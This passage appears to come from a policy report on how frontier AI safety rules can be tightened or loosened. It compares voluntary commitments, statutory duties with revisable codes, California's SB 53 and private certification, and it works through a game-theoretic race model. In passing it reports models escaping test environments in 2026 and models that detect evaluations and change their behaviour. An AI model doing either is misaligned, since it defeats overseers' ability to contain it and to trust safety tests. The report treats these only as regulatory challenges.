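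A general policy gives people much less protection than a specific promise. In *Hargreaves* (1996), prisoners had expected to become eligible for home leave after serving a third of their sentences, but the home secretary raised the requirement to half. The Court of Appeal held that they could expect only to have their cases considered under whatever policy was lawfully in force. A developer with a letter promising that a particular test would be enough for its next model might have a case like *Coughlan*, but one that had only planned around published guidance would be closer to the prisoners' position.

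EU courts similarly require that the authorities gave a precise assurance or created the expectation by their conduct. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted EU money to stop selling milk for five years. New rules then denied him a milk quota because he had produced nothing in the year used to calculate it. The Court of Justice ruled for the farmer, who could not have foreseen being denied a quota for doing what the EU had encouraged. A developer that delayed a model at the Commission's request could make a similar argument if a later rule penalised it for the delay.

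American courts focus on the agency's reasons for a change. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned a decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not properly considered requiring airbags alone. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court held that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one. But the agency must give a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. An agency that abandoned a hacking test would have to address its own earlier evidence that the test was necessary.

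New requirements also generally cannot make past conduct punishable. European human rights law prohibits this for criminal penalties, and EU courts apply the same principle to heavy regulatory fines. Under *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), US agencies cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has clearly allowed it. If a regulator began requiring a test in November, it could not fine a developer for skipping that test before a September release, but it could require the developer to run it before continuing to sell the model.

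### Tightening and loosening

None of these doctrines applies when a private company rewrites its own voluntary policy, so it can strengthen or weaken a commitment in a day. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No public authority could have imposed either measure as quickly through any of the procedures in the table.

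Anthropic can end both measures just as easily. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its scaling policy as current, so it could lift the pause without revising that policy. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had already criticised temporary slowdowns on these grounds, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation and described the voluntary steps as ones Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time".

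Public instruments are often easier to weaken than to strengthen, even when the formal procedure is the same. The EU AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal in April 2021 to taking effect in August 2024, but the EU postponed its high-risk rules in only 250 days. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a new date is much easier to draft than a new regulatory system. The same amendment tightened the law by banning AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes. The Commission had not proposed the ban. The Council first added it in March 2026, after a scandal over the chatbot Grok, and it became law within about four months. Legislatures can therefore tighten rules quickly when the harm is obvious and few companies want to defend it.

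The GPAI Code also makes tightening harder than loosening. Any signatory could decline an update that added a test, but would have little reason to reject one that removed a test. Signatories can also withdraw immediately, whereas the AI Office needs a new draft, a new assessment and new signatures to strengthen the text.

A regulator can also loosen a rule by not enforcing it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. A regulator that stopped checking whether developers ran a required test might therefore avoid the consultation and explanation that repealing the requirement would involve.

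The rules on retroactive penalties also favour loosening. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an offender benefits if the law later provides for a lighter penalty. If courts applied this to fines under the AI Act, a cut in the maximum fine could help a developer that had already broken the law, while an increase would apply only to later breaches.

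## Which form suits fast-moving safety requirements: the main arguments

A company can rewrite its own safety policy in a day, while public rules usually take months or years to revise. Four proposals are meant to combine some of that speed with legal force. They differ mainly on who should write the detailed requirements and what should happen to a developer that ignores them.

### Voluntary commitments first, law later

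Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, and Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, both argue that governments should start with voluntary commitments and turn them into law later. Their case rests on three premises:

1. *Nobody can yet write good detailed rules for AI, so companies should try out safety practices first.* Trial and error is a poor method if the first serious error is a catastrophe. Wildeford raises this objection himself. A dam collapse that killed 78 people in 1911 led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but nobody could pass a law after a disaster that killed everyone. Smaller failures can still teach regulators a good deal, as the escapes from test environments in 2026 did, provided that companies report them.
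2. *Companies will mostly keep their commitments in the meantime.* A developer that cuts safety work can release models sooner than its careful rivals, which puts pressure on them to do the same. In 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition among its reasons. Wildeford replies that companies that back out risk public anger, new regulation and negligence claims, but accepts that this works only if governments and the public pay attention.
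3. *Successful practices will then become law.* They may not. The Obama administration published a voluntary Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and drafted a bill in 2015 to make it enforceable. Industry and advocacy groups both attacked the draft, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu's counter-example is the Cybersecurity Framework that NIST published in 2014. Three years later the president required federal agencies to use it, and agencies that did so badly risked cuts to their IT budgets.

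Liu thinks the government could repeat the cybersecurity success because it is a major buyer of AI. But buying power gives it little influence over a developer that doesn't need its business, and NIST's framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure companies. Participation is also voluntary under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. The order invites developers to submit unreleased models for government assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, and it rules out mandatory licensing.

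Wildeford's main precedent is aviation, where he says airlines adopted voluntary standards that later became the basis for federal regulation. The early history doesn't fit this account very well. According to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the Federal Aviation Administration's profile of the first federal aviation regulator, businesses hoping to build a commercial industry pressed the government for safety standards. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, and the first binding regulations followed 225 days later. Pilots and aircraft owners in interstate commerce had to apply for licences by 1 May 1927. Later regulators learned from industry practice, but airlines developed much of that practice under a licensing system.

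### A game-theoretic model of voluntary commitments

Game theory offers another defence of voluntary commitments, provided that somebody can punish companies that break them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer can work safely at speed 1 at a small cost, or unsafely at a higher speed, *s*, at no cost. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

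If both developers work safely, they share the prize. If both work unsafely, they finish *s* times as fast but keep their gains only with probability 1 − *p*. Ignoring the small costs and benefits along the way, both do better by working safely if *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

That doesn't mean they will work safely, because an unsafe developer usually beats a safe one to the whole prize. In a population of developers who copy whoever does best, safe work wins out without any outside pressure only if:

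*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers race unsafely even though they would all do better by working safely. Below 33%, unsafe work produces the better outcome in the model, so punishing it counts as over-regulation.

Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both developers agree to it. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution slows the offender down. A developer that refuses to commit is never punished.

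This option improved the results in both situations. When the risk was low, most developers refused to commit and raced ahead, so punishment no longer held back innovation that was beneficial in the model. When the risk was in the middle range, developers did less unsafe work than when all unsafe developers faced punishment, especially if punishment was costly to impose. Developers gained little by refusing to commit, because those who enforced commitments also worked unsafely against anyone who refused. Anthropic's promise to delay if its competitors have contained their risks is similarly conditional. In the model, some developers committed and then cheated when punishment was inefficient.

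The model assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, which is its most serious weakness as a guide to catastrophic risk. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 10% risk of a disaster that also costs outsiders an amount *H*. With a prize of *B*, unsafe work is better for society only if:

1.5 × (0.9*B* − 0.1*H*) > *B*

This requires *H* to be less than about 2.3*B*. A race for a $10 billion prize would therefore do more harm than good if a disaster cost outsiders more than about $23 billion, even though it would be worthwhile under the original model.

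The model also assumes that violations are visible and that punishment follows. Neither is true of the White House Accord, and a developer that punished a rival by deliberately slowing it down might face an antitrust claim. Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Trust or Check?* (2026) adds users who monitor developers, but its regulators do not adapt their behaviour. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) still lists as an open question which regulatory arrangements best align companies' incentives with safety. Han and colleagues give a good reason to make commitments enforceable, but their model can't show whether a contract, a statute or a code would best enforce them.

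### A fixed duty with a revisable code

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that legislators begin with broad duties, such as keeping the risks from frontier models to an acceptable level, and that regulators closely supervise how companies meet them. More detailed rules would follow as good practice emerged. The EU has gone further by pairing broad duties with a fairly detailed code. Three premises support this approach:

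1. *A broad duty stays useful for longer than a detailed rule.* It also leaves companies less certain what they must do and makes a breach harder to prove. Schuett and colleagues answer that frontier developers are few and rich enough to cope with the uncertainty. They add that some rules can be specific from the start, such as those on what information companies must report.
2. *Regulators can judge a company's precautions even if they could not have designed them.* A regulator that relies on the company for information may end up relying on its judgement too. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. They would also bring in independent experts and perhaps station officials in developers' offices. Those officials would learn a lot, but might also come to see the risks as the developer does.
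3. *A regulator can revise the code quickly enough.* The first EU and Ofcom codes were slow to arrive. A small revision should be quicker, and the statutory duty continues to apply in the meantime.

It is less certain that rules will become more detailed over time. Schuett and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s. The detailed rules had been burdensome and had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident.

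### Company frameworks with penalties and verification

California's approach, which Singer and colleagues call "trust but verify" in their report for the Carnegie Endowment, leaves the first draft of the requirements to each company. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, calls the law a good first step but disputes that it is enough. They disagree about three premises:

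1. *Companies know most about their models, so they should design the precautions.* ARI objects that a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Singer and colleagues defend the approach by pointing to an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad methods and late ones leave people exposed. Lawmakers could still set a minimum standard while they gather evidence.
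2. *Penalties will make companies keep their promises.* A company can escape a promise by publishing a new policy without it, as ARI points out. Having to justify the change may embarrass the company but does not bring the test back.
3. *Outsiders can verify what companies do.* SB 53 has no routine checks, so ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits should help from 2028. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, identifies a harder problem, which is that some recent models detect evaluations and change their behaviour. Even full access to a model's weights and training logs may not solve this. An auditor can still check whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

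### Certified private standards with liability protection

Ball would let private certifiers write the standards and protect developers that meet them from some lawsuits. The proposal needs three premises:

1. *A single government regulator would be too slow and too easy to influence.* Ball expects lawyers, doctors and other professions threatened by AI to lobby such a regulator to hold the technology back, and doubts that Congress would fund it properly. Developers could influence private certifiers too, because they would choose them. Ball suggests limiting the share of certifiers' staff who come from the industry and keeping recent industry employees off their boards.
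2. *Competition will lead certifiers to invent better tests.* Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, modelled a compulsory version of this market and found that the result depends on how certifiers earn money. Good testing is expensive, so a certifier may earn more by doing it badly. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught doesn't solve this, because companies behave well once they know the testing is good, and the bounties stop. The researchers would instead pay certifiers every time unless they missed a violation they should have caught. That could work, but the government would need enough expertise to find the missed violations, and Ball doubts that government can keep up.
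3. *Protection from lawsuits will persuade developers to join.* A developer that already expects to win such lawsuits has little to gain. Ball replies that a certificate would also help developers sell to large companies, especially in regulated industries. This incentive is weaker for a developer that gives its models away.

### Whether binding rules have to be slow

All four proposals treat binding rules as too slow to keep up with frontier AI. This is often true of a whole statute, but some parts of a safety requirement go out of date faster than others. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks before release could last for decades, while the test itself and the score at which a model needs extra safeguards may be out of date within months. A legislature can put the duty in a statute and let a regulator change the test and the score.

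Only the legislature can change SB 53's computing threshold, so the law does not divide the work this way. ARI thinks California could update its law fairly easily but that Congress might take years to update a federal one. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which developers are covered, what their frameworks must contain and which incidents they must report.

Aviation shows that a regulator can make a binding rule within days if it already has the power to do so. According to Air Cargo News, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane crashed on 4 November 2025 after its left engine came off during take-off from Louisville, and four days later the FAA banned MD-11s from flying until their operators had inspected them. Under the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, such an order binds owners and operators as soon as they receive it.

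Investigators did not yet know why the engine had come off. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the FAA said the danger gave it "good cause" to skip the usual public consultation, and it invited comments afterwards. It estimated that the order affected 109 American aircraft. Later that month, the FAA replaced the order with one covering more models. For less urgent problems, it normally publishes a proposal and considers comments first, according to its *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*.

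A frontier AI regulator could have similar powers but would find them harder to use. The evidence for a dangerous ability might be a single disputed test, which is much less clear than a missing engine. Regulators also know far more about aircraft than about frontier models. The closest existing power belongs to the European Commission, which can keep a model off the market in urgent cases. Unlike the FAA, it must first make an initial finding that the company has broken the AI Act.

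### A new test that one developer refuses to run

Suppose researchers find that the newest models can take over the control systems of chemical plants, an ability that existing hacking tests do not measure. The researchers write a new test in two weeks. Every leading developer runs it except one, which calls it unreliable and plans to release a new model the following month.

Under voluntary commitments, the cooperative developers can adopt the test immediately, but nobody can make the remaining developer run it. It resembles a developer in the game-theoretic model that never commits and so never faces punishment. If it gains customers by releasing early, the others may drop the test. The government could refuse to buy its model. Consumer law would help only if the developer had misled people about its testing.

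A statutory duty to assess and reduce severe risks would already apply to the developer, so the regulator would not have to wait for a new version of the code. It could tell the developer about the danger and ask how the developer had assessed the risk. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission could also demand access to the model and run the test itself. The developer might be right that the test is unreliable, and could then offer a better one. If the developer had no good answer, the Commission could ask it to hold back the model or, in an emergency, keep the model off the market. A regulator that could only impose fines would probably act too late.

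Under California's SB 53, a developer that refuses to test for a newly discovered danger is in breach if its own framework commits it to such tests, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. If the framework covers only a fixed list of tests, refusing may be lawful. ARI notes that SB 53 itself would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk, even one it had found in a model already on the market.

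Private certifiers could add the test to their standards within days and withdraw the certificate of any developer that refused to run it. The developer would lose its protection from lawsuits but could still release the model, and might look for a certifier that did not require the test. A developer that had never sought a certificate would lose nothing.

Only the statutory duty can constrain the developer that refuses before it releases its model, and only if the regulator can also delay the release. The regulator would still depend on researchers and other developers to produce a good test that quickly, and private groups are probably better at that than a government consultation.

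### Who is responsible for a quickly written rule

When many people write a rule quickly, it can be hard to tell who is responsible if it fails. Suppose independent experts draft a code that includes a new safety test, companies help shape the code, and a regulator endorses it. If a model passes the test and then causes a disaster, the experts can say the regulator approved the test, the regulator can say it relied on the experts, and the developer can say it followed the code.

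Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three conditions: others must be able to see what someone did, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. These conditions can apply to the people who write a rule as well as to the companies that follow it. The EU code's drafters met the first condition reasonably well by publishing three drafts. But nobody could impose serious consequences on the 13 experts if their tests proved inadequate.

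The number of drafters matters less than whether one public body has to adopt the text and defend it. The Commission did this for the EU code when it formally assessed the code as adequate, although the arrangement is weaker because that assessment is hard to challenge in court. Having many drafters is a bigger problem for the standards that the Accord's six signatories plan to develop together, because no public body has to approve them. A company's own framework has an obvious author, but that helps the public only if someone can penalise the company for writing a bad one.

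Making one body responsible need not take long. The FAA took four days to issue its order on the MD-11, which set out the agency's reasons and legal authority and specified which manager had to approve each inspection method.
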